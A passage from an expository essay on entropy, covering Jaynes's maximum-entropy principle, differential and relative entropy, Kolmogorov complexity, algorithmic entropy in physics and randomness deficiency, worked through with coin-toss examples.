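The main argument for treating the two as one concept comes from *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), in which Jaynes turned Shannon's measure into a rule for choosing probabilities. According to this *maximum-entropy principle*, someone with partial knowledge should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that fits what they know. Any other choice would assume something they don't know. *What is Information?* (2016) gives the simplest case, in which a person who knows only the number of states must treat them all as equally likely.

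Suppose a physicist knows the energies E of a system's microstates and its average energy U. The task is to maximize −Σ p ln p while the probabilities add up to one and Σ pE equals U. With a Lagrange multiplier for each condition, the maximum satisfies

−ln p − 1 − α − βE = 0,

so p is proportional to e^(−βE). This is the Boltzmann distribution, the standard one for a system at a fixed temperature, with β equal to 1/kT. Dividing by the sum of all these exponentials, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The usual rules of equilibrium statistical mechanics then follow. Since the Gibbs entropy of this distribution changes by ∫dQ/T along a reversible path, Jaynes's argument leads all the way from telegrams to Clausius.

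To apply the principle to the biased coins, suppose we know only that a row of 100 coins shows 90 heads on average. The coins might be stuck together, so that all show heads nine times in ten and all show tails otherwise. That distribution has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because it makes a strong assumption about how the coins depend on one another. The maximum-entropy distribution makes them independent, each with a 90 per cent chance of heads, and has an entropy of 46.9 bits. If the coins were atomic magnets that needed some energy to flip from "heads" to "tails", this would be their Boltzmann distribution at the temperature where each such flip makes a state nine times less likely. Their Gibbs entropy would be 4.5 × 10^-22 J/K, which is 46.9 bits converted to physical units.

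In *Thermodynamic Entropy as Information*, Fisher and Hong (2025) compressed atomic positions from computer simulations of solids and liquids, using an algorithm that exploits correlations between the atoms' displacements. The materials included aluminium, silicon and tungsten near their melting points. Converting the number of bits into J/K gave entropies within 2 J/K per mole (about a third of a bit per atom) of those from a standard method. Fisher and Hong conclude that thermodynamic entropy is literally Shannon entropy. But compression supplies only part of the physics. The simulation has to produce microstates with the right frequencies, and for absolute entropies they added a separate contribution from the electrons.

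Shannon's formula applies to any list of positive numbers that add up to one, including the shares of votes in an election, so the mathematical match alone doesn't show that Shannon's measure and thermodynamic entropy are the same quantity. *Can entropy be defined for and the Second Law applied to the entire universe?* (2017) therefore reserves the word "entropy" for the largest value Shannon's measure can take for a given system, which it has at equilibrium. For an ideal gas, this maximum equals the accepted physical entropy after corrections for quantum uncertainty and for the particles being indistinguishable. Under this definition, entropy is not a function of time and is undefined for a gas halfway through its expansion. The definition is stricter than most physicists' usage and would rule out the Gibbs entropy of anything out of equilibrium.

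A deeper objection is that the maximum entropy principle does not by itself explain why statistical mechanics agrees with experiment. Jaynes wrote that the principle's results are the best estimates one could make from the available information, whether or not they agree with experiment, but engineers rely on statistical mechanics because it does agree. In Hahn's spin-echo experiment, someone who maximized entropy knowing only that the sample had no net magnetization would fail to predict the echo. Jaynes could reply that this person left out the sample's history, and that a wrong prediction shows which information was missing. That reply is fair, but it means that we need experiments and the laws of motion to choose the constraints, because the principle does not supply them.

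Mathematically, Gibbs entropy seems to be Shannon entropy applied to a distribution over the microstates of a physical system. Most Shannon entropies are of other distributions and have nothing to do with heat.

### Continuous states

So far the outcomes have been separate items, such as coin faces. The position of a ball in a straight trough varies continuously, so specifying it exactly would take infinitely many bits. In *Dealing with infinite entropy* (2023), Altair compares this to a game of Guess Who? in which the other player may choose any real number between 0 and 1, so the questions never end.

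Shannon's formula for this case, now called *differential entropy*, replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density: −∫ p(x) log2 p(x) dx. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a trough four metres long, the density is 1/4 per metre and the differential entropy is two bits. In centimetres the density is 1/400 and the result is 8.6 bits. In kilometres the result is about −8 bits, which can't be a number of questions. Altair explains the figures as the number of halvings needed to narrow the position down to a range one unit long. It takes two halvings to get from four metres to one metre. Getting from four metres to one kilometre takes about eight doublings instead, so the number of halvings is negative.

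The infinite part cancels when we compare two distributions. If we divide the trough into millimetres, a ball that may be anywhere in it has 11.97 bits of entropy, while one confined to a single metre has 9.97. With micrometres the figures are 21.93 and 19.93. Both entropies grow without limit as the divisions shrink, but the difference stays at two bits. Altair compares this to people who live at the tops of skyscrapers and have never seen the ground. They can't tell how tall any building is, and it may have no bottom, but they can see that one roof is two storeys higher than another.

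Fisher and Hong's data behave in the same way. Each time they halved the permitted error in the atoms' positions, the entropy rose by close to three bits per atom, or one bit for each direction in space. The increase was nearly the same for solids and liquids, so the entropy of melting hardly changed. To obtain absolute entropies they had to fix the precision, and they chose the thermal de Broglie wavelength, the scale at which quantum mechanics makes an atom's position uncertain.

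The cancellation requires dividing both distributions into cells of the same size, but whether cells are the same size depends on the quantity being measured. Suppose one workshop cuts cubes with sides between 1 and 2 centimetres and another cuts them between 2 and 3, with all lengths in each range equally likely. When the cubes are measured by side length, both workshops' outputs have a differential entropy of zero bits. When they are measured by volume, the second workshop's output has 1.5 bits more than the first's, because the same difference in length changes the volume of a large cube more than that of a small one. Both measures are reasonable, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

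Shannon saw that continuous entropy measures randomness relative to "an assumed standard", the chosen coordinates. To remove this dependence on coordinates, we can choose a *reference measure*, m, which assigns a size to every region, and calculate −∫ p log2(p/m) dx. A change of coordinates alters p and m by the same factor, so the result stays the same. If m is a probability distribution, the result is minus the relative entropy. The method of maximum entropy also needs a reference measure, and *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) describes a version that starts from a prior distribution and uses relative entropy to update it. For a gas, physics provides a natural measure, volume in phase space, with Planck's constant setting the unit.

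A valley floor has no such natural unit. If a ball is equally likely to start anywhere on the floor and always ends in a region covering 1/1024 of the area, the relative entropy of its final distribution with respect to its starting distribution is at least ten bits, however finely the ground is divided. It is exactly ten bits if the ball is equally likely to end anywhere in that region. If the ball always ends at one exact point, the relative entropy is infinite, so a finite number of bits still requires a limit on precision.

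### Altair's "abstract entropy"

Altair wanted a definition that would work for gases, messages and Rubik's Cubes. *Introduction to abstract entropy* defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it from all the other states in a given set. This definition doesn't require heat, energy or random variables, but it does require an agreed way of labelling states. Altair calls entropy "subjective" in this sense, though he says the number is fixed once people agree on a scheme.

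Altair's first scheme gives each state a string of 0s and 1s and uses the shortest strings first. One state gets the empty string, two get strings of length one, four get strings of length two, and so on. A Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10^19 positions, so a typical position needs about 65 bits. Someone who wants to solve it might give the empty string to the solved cube and short strings to positions a few turns away. Low-entropy states are then rare simply because short strings are rare. Altair thinks this is also how entropy came to be associated with order, because people notice ordered states, which are few, and can give them the short strings.

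His second scheme labels each state with the answers to the yes/no questions that identify it, as in Guess Who?. These labels form a prefix code. With the best questions, the average label length is the Shannon entropy, or slightly more when the probabilities don't halve evenly.

For 31 states, the first scheme, which uses the shortest strings, gives an average length of 3.16, while the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of 31, or 4.95. The average is lower because it leaves out the information a reader needs to tell where each string stops. The strings of any one length already use up the whole allowance in Kraft's inequality, so the full set, which includes several lengths, is far from being a prefix code. Adding an end marker removes the apparent saving.

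A commenter on the post liked the approach but objected to the name. Information theorists call minus the log of a single state's probability its surprisal, and the commenter wanted to reserve "entropy" for the average. Altair answered that averages usually share a name with what they average; for example, an average number of apples is still a number of apples. The commenter replied that entropy is different because the same distribution determines both the surprisals and the weights used to average them. Unlike the number of apples in a bowl, a state's surprisal depends on its probability. Weighting the surprisals by a different distribution gives a cross-entropy instead of an entropy.

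In Altair's scheme, however, a state has a label of a certain length before anyone assigns probabilities, and he felt that "surprisal" would suggest information theory where it didn't belong. Starting from single states was also the point of his series, which would later cover Kolmogorov complexity. He liked "description length" best of the alternatives and said he was open to changing the term.

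The commenter seems to be right about the word "entropy". Physicists and information theorists both use it for a distribution. If it were also used for single states, one would have to say that the biased coins, a source with an entropy of 46.9 bits, had produced a row with an entropy of 15.2 bits. But Altair planned to define optimization for individual states, which was a good reason to want a number for each one. Under fair coins, a strictly alternating row of 100 has a surprisal of 100 bits, the same as any jumbled row. A labelling that gives patterned rows shorter descriptions can distinguish the two.

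## Kolmogorov complexity and when it agrees with the other two

One way to give patterned rows of coins shorter descriptions than jumbled ones is to require every description to be a computer program. This leads to Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s.

### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x of 0s and 1s, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The program runs on a fixed *universal computer*, which can simulate any other computer given the right program. Chess games, novels and the positions of molecules also have a complexity once we fix a way to encode them as strings. For a row of coins, we can write heads as 1 and tails as 0.

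A row of 100 coins is too short for measuring complexity, so suppose a million coins all show heads. The program then amounts to "print 1 a million times". *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows that the complexity of n identical digits is at most log n + 2 log log n plus a constant. Here the first two terms come to about 29 bits, which specify the number one million, and the constant covers the rest of the program. A strictly alternating row needs nearly the same program. A string can also look random and still be simple, like the binary digits of the square root of 2, which a short program can calculate (Zurek, 1989, *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*).

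The program has to print x and nothing else, then halt. Without this rule, every string would count as simple, because a short loop can print all binary strings. Zurek remarks that a program that prints a whole set is often shorter than one that prints a single member, since the latter also has to specify which member to print.

The programs must also form a prefix code, so that the computer can detect where each one ends. Kraft's inequality then applies to programs, and the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings is at most one. But a program that lists the digits of x must then also specify how many there are. For a million coins, this adds at most about 40 bits, plus a constant.

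### Most strings have no shorter description

There are 2^n strings of length n. A program that shortens one of them by more than 10 bits is itself at most n − 11 bits long. The number of binary strings of that length or less is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1,

and each of them prints at most one string. So fewer than 2^(n−10) of the 2^n strings, or fewer than 1 in 1,024, have a program that saves more than 10 bits.

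The argument works for any computer and any method of compression. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, and fewer than 1 in 2^100,000 rows of a million coins can be shortened by 10 per cent. A row of fair coins therefore almost always has a complexity close to its length. Compression works on text and photographs because they are among the very few strings that have patterns.

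### Why nobody can compute it

The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). Ebtekar and Hutter describe a "universal compression algorithm" that runs every program at most slightly longer than x for a limited time, and keeps the shortest one that prints x and halts. As the time limit grows, the length of that program falls until it reaches K(x). But nobody can be sure when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x and halt.

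A lower limit is much harder to find. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could calculate the complexity of any string. We could build it into a program of perhaps 11,000 bits that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

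Chaitin extended the argument to proofs by replacing the calculation with a search through all possible proofs. The result is what Baez (2023), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, calls the "complexity barrier". For any finite and consistent set of axioms, there is a number C such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that any particular string has a complexity above C. For the usual axioms of mathematics, C is probably far below a million, so although almost every row of a million coins has a complexity of about a million, we can't prove this of any particular row.

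Baez also describes Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This variant is computable because once we have found one program that prints x, we only have to test the finitely many programs short and fast enough to have a lower total.

### Changing the computer

The shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi compare LISP and Java. A LISP program can include a translator for Java programs, so the complexity of a string in LISP is at most its complexity in Java plus a constant for the translator. The same is true with the languages swapped, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. This result holds for any two universal computers and is called the *invariance theorem*.

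Ebtekar and Hutter estimate how much the constant matters in physics. They assume a translator much larger than any practical one they know of, at 12 GiB, which is about 10^11 bits or less than 10^-12 joules per kelvin. At 23 bits per molecule, a litre of hydrogen at room temperature and pressure has an entropy of about 5.7 × 10^23 bits, or 5.4 J/K, more than five trillion times the size of the translator.

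For a Rubik's Cube, the constant can be larger than the number of bits needed to specify a position. A position takes about 65 bits, while a translator of just one kilobyte takes 8,000. For any scrambled position, someone can design a computer that prints it when given the single digit 0, and that ignores the first digit of any program starting with 1 and runs the rest as usual. This computer is still universal, and every other position becomes only one bit more complex than before, but the scrambled position now has a complexity of one bit, which is less than that of the solved cube.

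### One program or all of them

In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022), Nate Soares, who works on agent foundations, objects to using only the shortest program. He argues that something can also be simple because many programs produce it. For example, a program that draws a three-dimensional scene must place the origin of its coordinates somewhere, perhaps in a corner of the room or at its centre. Specifying this choice makes the program longer. But if every choice leads to a similar program for the same scene, there seems to be little reason to count the scene as more complex.

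Suppose we choose the bits of a program by tossing a fair coin. Each program of length L then has probability 2^(−L). The probability that a random program prints x is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that print x, and Soares defines the complexity of x as the surprisal of this event. 256 programs of equal length add as much to this probability as one program that is eight bits shorter.

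The two measures can lead to different predictions. If one four-bit program predicts that the next digit is 0 and three five-bit programs predict 1, the prediction from the shortest program is 0. Soares's measure adds up the programs' weights, which come to 1/16 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so it gives 1 a probability of 60 per cent. Solomonoff's method of prediction also adds up the weights of all programs that fit the data.

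Commenters replied that, for finite strings, the two measures differ by at most a constant. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) derives this from the *coding theorem*. The weights of all the strings sum to at most one, so by Kraft's inequality some prefix code gives each string a codeword about as long as its complexity on Soares's measure. A fixed program can decode these codewords by running all programs in parallel and assigning codewords as they halt. The decoder and the codeword together form a single program for the string, so a string with a great many long programs must also have a fairly short one.

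Soares accepted this and added it to his post, but he still thinks the difference matters. If the constant were 10 bits, the full set of programs could have about a thousand times the weight of the shortest one. He suspects that this is the case for the laws of physics, because they require many arbitrary choices of convention that don't affect what happens. Nobody has calculated either measure for the laws of physics, and Soares calls his own grasp of the relevant theory "tenuous". A reviewer of the post pointed out that specialists already knew the main result, and another noted that the gap is not constant for infinite sequences.

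Soares's measure seems more natural because it makes a string's complexity a surprisal. But the choice between the two measures makes no practical difference to the entropy of a gas, which the constant hardly changes. The constant might matter for a 65-bit puzzle, but the figure there is already arbitrary because it depends on the choice of computer.

### Average complexity and Shannon entropy

Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly. A source that sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, but Grünwald and Vitányi point out that both messages can be arbitrarily complex. For example, they might be two encyclopedias that the sender and receiver already have.

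The average complexity of a source's messages is nevertheless close to its entropy if the distribution is simple. For any distribution p that a computer can calculate,

H(p) ≤ Σ p(x) K(x) ≤ H(p) + K(p) + a constant,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities. The first inequality holds because the shortest programs form a prefix code, and no prefix code has an average length below the entropy. For the second, we can describe any message by giving a program for p followed by the message's codeword in the best code for p. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) stresses that K(p) has nothing directly to do with how large the probabilities are. For example, a distribution that gives one encyclopedia a probability of 1 has no entropy, but K(p) is about as large as the complexity of the encyclopedia.

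If the computer is given p as input, the term K(p) disappears, and the average complexity equals the entropy up to a constant. Complexity given some information y is called *conditional complexity*, K(x | y). For a million coins that land heads nine times in ten, a very short program can compute p, so the average complexity of a row is about 469,000 bits, close to the entropy, even if the computer isn't given p.

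Single rows also tend to be close to this figure. Given the distribution, a sample's complexity is never more than a constant above its surprisal, and it is more than 10 bits below its surprisal in fewer than 1 in 1,024 cases. The amount by which the complexity falls below the surprisal is the sample's *randomness deficiency*. Baez gives a version for long messages. If we draw n strings independently from a distribution and join them together, the ratio of the result's complexity to n times the entropy tends to 1 as n grows, with probability 1.

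### From strings to gases

Charles Bennett proposed in 1982 that the entropy of a single microstate is its Kolmogorov complexity, which requires neither a macrostate nor a probability distribution.

Zurek applied the idea to a gas by dividing phase space into small cells and asking for the shortest program that draws a picture of which cells contain a molecule. Suppose there are ten molecules in 1,000 cells. Listing the ten cell numbers takes 99.7 bits, but 21.8 of these record only their order, which makes no difference to the picture. A typical arrangement therefore needs about 77.9 bits, plus the fixed part of the program. Leaving out the order has the same effect as the division by N! that resolves the Gibbs paradox. With realistic numbers of molecules and cells, Zurek's method gives the Sackur–Tetrode equation, the standard formula for the entropy of an ideal gas.

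Like Jaynes's critics, Zurek thought that a broken glass is more disordered than a whole one regardless of what anyone knows about it. But an engine can only use what its designer or operator knows about the gas inside it. Zurek therefore defined *physical entropy* as the sum of the Shannon entropy that remains after a measurement and the Kolmogorov complexity of the record of the measurement's results.

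Suppose an observer uncovers half of a row of a million hidden coins, assuming that they are fair. If the row is a typical random sequence, the missing information falls from 1,000,000 bits to 500,000, while the record grows to about 500,000 bits, so their sum, the physical entropy, is unchanged. If the row strictly alternates between heads and tails, the missing information falls by the same amount, but the record can be described in a few dozen bits plus a constant, so the physical entropy almost halves. When the observer uncovers the rest, it drops to the Kolmogorov complexity of the alternating row.

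The observer's choice of measurements is part of Zurek's definition. Péter Gács, a computer scientist, removed this dependence in the 1990s by fixing a coarse-graining in advance. His *algorithmic entropy* is

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x),

where x is now the cell that contains the system's microstate and π(x) is the volume of that cell in phase space. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the cell, and the second is the number needed to locate the microstate within it.

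If the cells are macrostates in the usual sense, the second term is much larger than the first. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine describing a system by a hundred quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of its parts, each to a dozen significant figures. Such a description takes about 4,000 bits. For a litre of hydrogen, log π(x) is about 5.7 × 10^23 bits, so S(x) is almost equal to the Boltzmann entropy. *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (2026), a recent version of Gács's paper, calls S(x) "a slight correction" to Boltzmann's entropy.

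With very small cells of equal volume, we can take one cell as the unit, and S(x) is then K(x). If B is a macrostate with a short description, we can identify any of its cells by describing B and giving the cell's number, so K(x) is at most K(B) + log |B| plus a constant, where |B| is the number of cells in B. By the counting argument, nearly all the cells in B have a complexity close to log |B|, which is again the Boltzmann entropy. One consequence of the upper bound, which *A Physical Framework for Algorithmic Entropy* (Edmonds, 2026) calls the "Not Alone" principle, is that a highly complex microstate in a simply described macrostate must share that macrostate with an enormous number of others.

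The log π(x) term also makes the result less sensitive to the size of the cells. If we halve the cells' width in all six directions of position and momentum, log π(x) falls by six bits per molecule. For a typical state, K(x) rises by the same amount, because the program has to print one more binary digit of each coordinate, so the total stays the same.

### When the entropies agree

Ebtekar and Hutter give three conditions under which a state's algorithmic entropy, its surprisal and the Gibbs or Shannon entropy of a distribution are nearly equal. The distribution must have a short description. It must also have a *typical set*, meaning that most of its samples have a surprisal close to the average. The state must be one of these typical samples.

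A million coins, each with a nine in ten chance of landing heads, normally meet all the conditions. We can describe their distribution in a sentence. The surprisal of a row has a standard deviation of about 950 bits, only 0.2 per cent of the 469,000-bit average, so nearly every row the coins produce is typical and has a complexity of about 469,000 bits. An ideal gas at equilibrium in an isolated container also meets the conditions. It has many more molecules than there are coins, and its surprisal varies even less relative to the average. A gas away from equilibrium meets them too if its distribution is simple and has a typical set.

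The entropies can disagree if any of the conditions fails. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the algorithmic entropy is the physically correct one in each such case.

**A complex distribution.** Suppose someone tosses a million fair coins and writes down the results. The distribution that gives this sequence a probability of 1 has zero Shannon entropy, but the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly about a million bits. The zero entropy reflects that someone with the list could turn every coin to heads without losing any information. The list is a physical object that still holds the million bits afterwards, and algorithmic entropy includes them once we count the list as part of the system.

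This is a good reason to include the list, but it doesn't show that Gibbs's formula is wrong, because the error comes from leaving the list out. Someone who knows only that the list matches the coins would assign the pair a distribution with a million bits of entropy, which is also the pair's complexity.

The entropy of a mixture may not describe any individual case if the mixture has no typical set. Suppose a robot tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Draining it releases 10,000 joules as heat at 300 kelvin, which raises the entropy of the surroundings by 33.3 J/K. An observer who can't see the coin gives each outcome a probability of one half, and the entropy of this mixture is the average of the two possible entropies plus one bit. A calculation based on that entropy predicts that the battery can do about 5,000 joules of work. This is the correct average over many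 robots, but each robot's battery can do either 10,000 joules of work or none.

The algorithmic entropy of the actual state gives the right answer in both cases. But so does the Boltzmann entropy, and Goldstein and colleagues used their very similar example of the heated room to argue for it. The robot example therefore supports assigning entropy to the actual state of a system, but it does not favour defining that entropy with programs rather than macrostates.

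Surprisal and complexity can differ greatly when a state is untypical. Suppose the million coins spell out the binary digits of the square root of 2. Under fair coins the row has a surprisal of a million bits, but its complexity is only the length of a short program that computes the digits. An engineer who treats the row as random will conclude that it can't yield any work. A machine that can compress the row could extract up to 2.9 × 10^-15 joules of work from it at 300 kelvin, and to the engineer it would seem to break the second law.

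This case is the strongest support for algorithmic entropy, because the Boltzmann entropy based on the number of heads also misses the pattern. But a short program may exist that no one can find. Modern ciphers can turn a secret key of 256 bits into a million bits that look random to anyone without the key. The complexity of the resulting string is at most that of the key and the cipher, perhaps a few thousand bits, so in principle the string could yield a lot of work. An engineer without the key might have to try 2^256 possibilities, and each attempt takes time and energy. Jaynes's two kinds of argon likewise yield work only to someone with the right pistons. So algorithmic entropy seems to measure how much work the best possible machine could extract, which may be far more than people could extract with any machine they can build.

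### How objective is algorithmic entropy?

Algorithmic entropy requires no averaging and no prior probabilities, so Ebtekar and Hutter claim that it has "a more objective physical meaning" than Gibbs entropy. However, it still depends on the choice of computer and coarse-graining.

Ebtekar and Hutter accept that the choice of computer matters and suggest that physics might limit it. A realistic machine would have a microscopic control unit that reads and writes on a long tape, and such a small unit could not store a complicated string. For a large system, this would rule out computers that give a very complicated state a short description by having it built in. However, a position of a Rubik's Cube takes only 65 bits to store, so a computer built to print a particular scrambled position might still qualify. They hope to make their argument rigorous in later work.

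The effect of the coarse-graining depends on the state. Suppose a jumbled row of a million coins has exactly 500,000 heads. If each cell contains all the rows with a given number of heads, the row's algorithmic entropy is about 999,990 bits, plus a few dozen for the number of heads. If each row has its own cell, the entropy is almost certainly within a few dozen bits of this, apart from the constants. *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* describes this agreement as the main advantage of the definition, because different coarse-grainings approximate the same underlying quantity. But for a strictly alternating row, the first coarse-graining still gives about a million bits, while the second gives 29 plus a constant. The approximation fails for patterned states, which optimizers often produce.

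Zurek proposed including a description of the coarse-graining in the program. An elaborate grid drawn to make a jumbled state look simple would then make the program longer. This doesn't decide between two simple coarse-grainings, such as the two for the coins. Ebtekar and Hutter choose on physical grounds, using ordinary macrostates for surroundings that mix quickly and very small cells for everything else. Each possible content of a computer's memory has to be a separate state, since the memory would be useless if its contents mixed.

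Algorithmic entropy is well defined without the Markov assumption, but Ebtekar and Hutter need the assumption to prove that the entropy tends to increase. Suppose a gas starts in a simple state and its cells follow an exact deterministic law. We can then describe its present state by giving the initial state, the law and the elapsed time. Specifying the age of the universe in units of the Planck time, the shortest interval commonly used in physics, takes at most about 219 bits. The gas's complexity could therefore have risen by only a few hundred bits plus the length of the law, which is almost nothing in J/K.

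Zurek expected complexity to increase even under a deterministic law, because the elapsed time labels each state, and a typical label is very long. This argument works only over the time a gas needs to pass through all its possible states, which is vastly longer than the age of the universe. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) instead attributes the second law to the initial state containing no information about the law of motion. Ebtekar and Hutter reply that this independence prevents complexity from decreasing, but that a significant increase would require an extremely complicated law. In their theory, the increase comes from randomness in the motion between cells, and only a suitable coarse-graining can supply this randomness.

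With that randomness, their second law tightly limits how far the entropy can fall. The probability is below δ that it falls by more than the complexity of the elapsed time plus log(1/δ), apart from a small constant. Even for δ = 2^-1000, the log term is only 1,000 bits. The law applies between any two moments and requires no distribution for the initial state, but it depends on the Markov assumption.

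Finally, nobody can compute K, though an objective quantity should ideally be measurable. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that K's uncomputability is an advantage. Suppose there were a rival entropy for which a program could prove that particular states have high values. A short program could then search for such a state and print it. Given an existing copy of the state, one could run the program to make a second copy, use the second to erase the first reversibly, and then run the program backwards to remove the second. Only the short program would remain. The rival entropy would have fallen sharply without rising elsewhere, so it could not obey a second law.

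The argument explains why no computable substitute will do, but it doesn't help anyone calculate an entropy. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* acknowledges that in practice one has to rely on more conventional definitions of entropy. To find the algorithmic entropy of a litre of hydrogen, a physicist assumes that its state is typical of a simple distribution and calculates the entropy of that distribution with Gibbs's formula.

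## Measuring how surprising a single outcome is

Every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 100 bits, and one of these sequences is bound to occur. A jumbled sequence with 53 heads therefore has the same surprisal as 100 heads in a row, although only the run of heads would astonish most people and make them ask to look at the coins.

The puzzle remains for longer rows. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that an endless series of 1s is as probable as any other endless series of fair binary digits, even though it breaks the law of large numbers, which requires half the digits to be 1s in the long run. A useful measure of surprise should be high for a row like this and low for a jumbled one, and fair coins should rarely produce a high value.

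### An ordering chosen before the toss

Statisticians usually rank the possible outcomes and calculate a *tail probability*, the total probability of all outcomes ranked at least as high as the one that occurred. The score, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability. If we rank rows by their number of heads, the row of 100 heads has a tail probability of 1/2^100 and scores 100 bits. The jumbled row has 53 heads, and about 31 per cent of rows have at least that many, so it scores only 1.7 bits.

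The chance of scoring m bits or more is at most 2^(−m), because the rows that do so are at the top of the ranking and have at most that probability between them. This holds for any ranking, but different rankings pick out different rows:

| Row of 100 fair coins | Surprisal (bits) | Score when ranked by heads | Score when ranked by neighbouring pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100 | 100 | 0 |
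| Strictly alternating | 100 | 0.9 | 99 |
| Jumbled, with 53 heads and 51 differing pairs | 100 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Someone who chooses the ranking after seeing the coins can rank all rows by how many coins agree with the jumbled row, which then comes first and scores 100 bits. This works for any row, so the score is no longer evidence of anything. Finzi and colleagues describe how the same problem defeated early attempts to define a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test. For each sequence, there is a test that checks only whether the data differ from that sequence. The sequence itself fails this test, so no sequence passes every test.

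We can correct for a choice of rankings if we know how many were tried. Suppose an analyst writes down 1,000 rankings before the toss and reports the best score. The chance that at least one of them gives m bits or more is at most 1,000 × 2^(−m). If we subtract ten bits from the best score, the chance that the result is m bits or more is again at most 2^(−m). If the list includes "agreement with this row" for each of the 2^100 rows, the correction is at least 100 bits, so the corrected score can't be above zero.

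In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf proposed allowing only tests that a computer can carry out. One such test in *Randomness* counts the 1s in the odd positions of a sequence before the first 0 in an odd position. Fair coins reach a count of m with probability 2^(−m). If a row of 100 coins has heads in all 50 odd positions and an even mixture in the others, this test gives 50 bits, while ranking by the total of 75 heads gives only 21.8 bits. A *universal* test detects any pattern that some computable test detects, losing at most a constant number of bits for each test. It measures how far the row can be compressed.

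### Randomness deficiency

As a formula, the *randomness deficiency* of an outcome x under the reference distribution P is

d(x) = −log2 P(x) − K(x | P).

An outcome's randomness deficiency is its negative log probability, in bits, minus its Kolmogorov complexity. For a million fair coins, it is almost a million bits if they all show heads and near zero if they are jumbled. Unlike the score from a single ranking, it is also high for coins that alternate between heads and tails and for coins that match the binary digits of the square root of 2.

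The proof that high values are rare takes only a few lines. If an outcome has a deficiency of at least m, its surprisal is at least K(x | P) + m, which means that

P(x) ≤ 2^(−m) × 2^(−K(x | P)).

If we add up both sides over all such outcomes, the left side becomes the probability of getting one of them. On the right, the terms 2^(−K(x | P)) sum to at most one, by Kraft's inequality. The probability of a deficiency of m bits or more is therefore at most 2^(−m), which is less than one in a million when m is 20.

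The proof relies on programs that form a prefix code. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) warns that with plain complexity, which drops this requirement, the deficiency can be high for a large share of the outcomes. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 1,024 at random and tosses that many coins. Every sequence of results has a surprisal of one bit per coin plus ten bits for the number of coins. A plain program can list the results without specifying how many there are, so every sequence seems to have a deficiency of ten bits, less a constant. With up to about a million coins, the ten bits would become 20. A prefix program has to specify the length, which removes this spurious deficiency.

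The bound contains no unknown constant, so it holds for 100 coins as well as for a million. But a patterned row's deficiency still depends on the choice of computer. If the shortest program for "all heads" takes 60 bits, 100 heads has a deficiency of 40 bits, which fair coins reach less than once in 10^12 attempts. Someone could design a computer after the toss that prints the jumbled row when given a single bit, and on that computer the row would have a deficiency of 99 bits. The computer, like a ranking, must therefore be fixed before the toss.

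Ebtekar and Hutter describe the deficiency as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable two hypotheses make the same observation. This follows from rewriting the definition as

d(x) = log2 [2^(−K(x | P)) / P(x)].

One hypothesis is the reference distribution P. The alternative gives each outcome x a weight of 2^(−K(x | P)), so it favours outcomes with short programs. These weights are not quite a probability distribution, because they add up to slightly less than one. With a deficiency of 40 bits, the alternative makes 100 heads about a trillion (2^40) times as probable as fair coins do.

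The alternative is called universal because it allows for every computable explanation at once. If Q is another distribution for the coins, the deficiency is at least log2 [Q(x)/P(x)] minus the length of a description of Q, apart from a constant. When 900,000 coins out of a million show heads and Q is the distribution for coins that land heads nine times in ten, the logarithm is 531,000 bits, and Q takes very few bits to describe. If Q is made up afterwards to fit a jumbled row, the logarithm is 1,000,000 bits, but describing Q takes about as many.

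*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the same interpretation, but adds that statisticians usually assume some properties of the unknown distribution, so simpler tests are probably enough for them.

The ratio can also be understood as a bet. A gambler stakes one pound before the toss and receives 2^d(x) pounds afterwards. If P is correct, the average payout is at most one pound, so the gambler can't expect to profit. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* uses this limit on the average payout to define a test. The limit implies that a payout of m pounds or more has a probability of at most 1/m, so someone who wins a trillion pounds has a good reason to doubt that the coins were fair.

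Watching the coins one at a time also makes it possible to cheat by choosing when to stop. A person who recalculates an ordinary tail probability after each toss, and stops as soon as it falls below 5 per cent, will eventually succeed even with fair coins. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* gives a stronger bound for a version of the deficiency suited to growing sequences. The probability that this version ever exceeds m bits is still at most 2^(−m), so the bound holds even if the person chooses when to stop.

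Since K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate the deficiency exactly, but any short program for the row gives a lower limit on it. Finding a pattern therefore justifies calling the row surprising, but a row with no known pattern isn't necessarily random.

### Surprise as a change of belief

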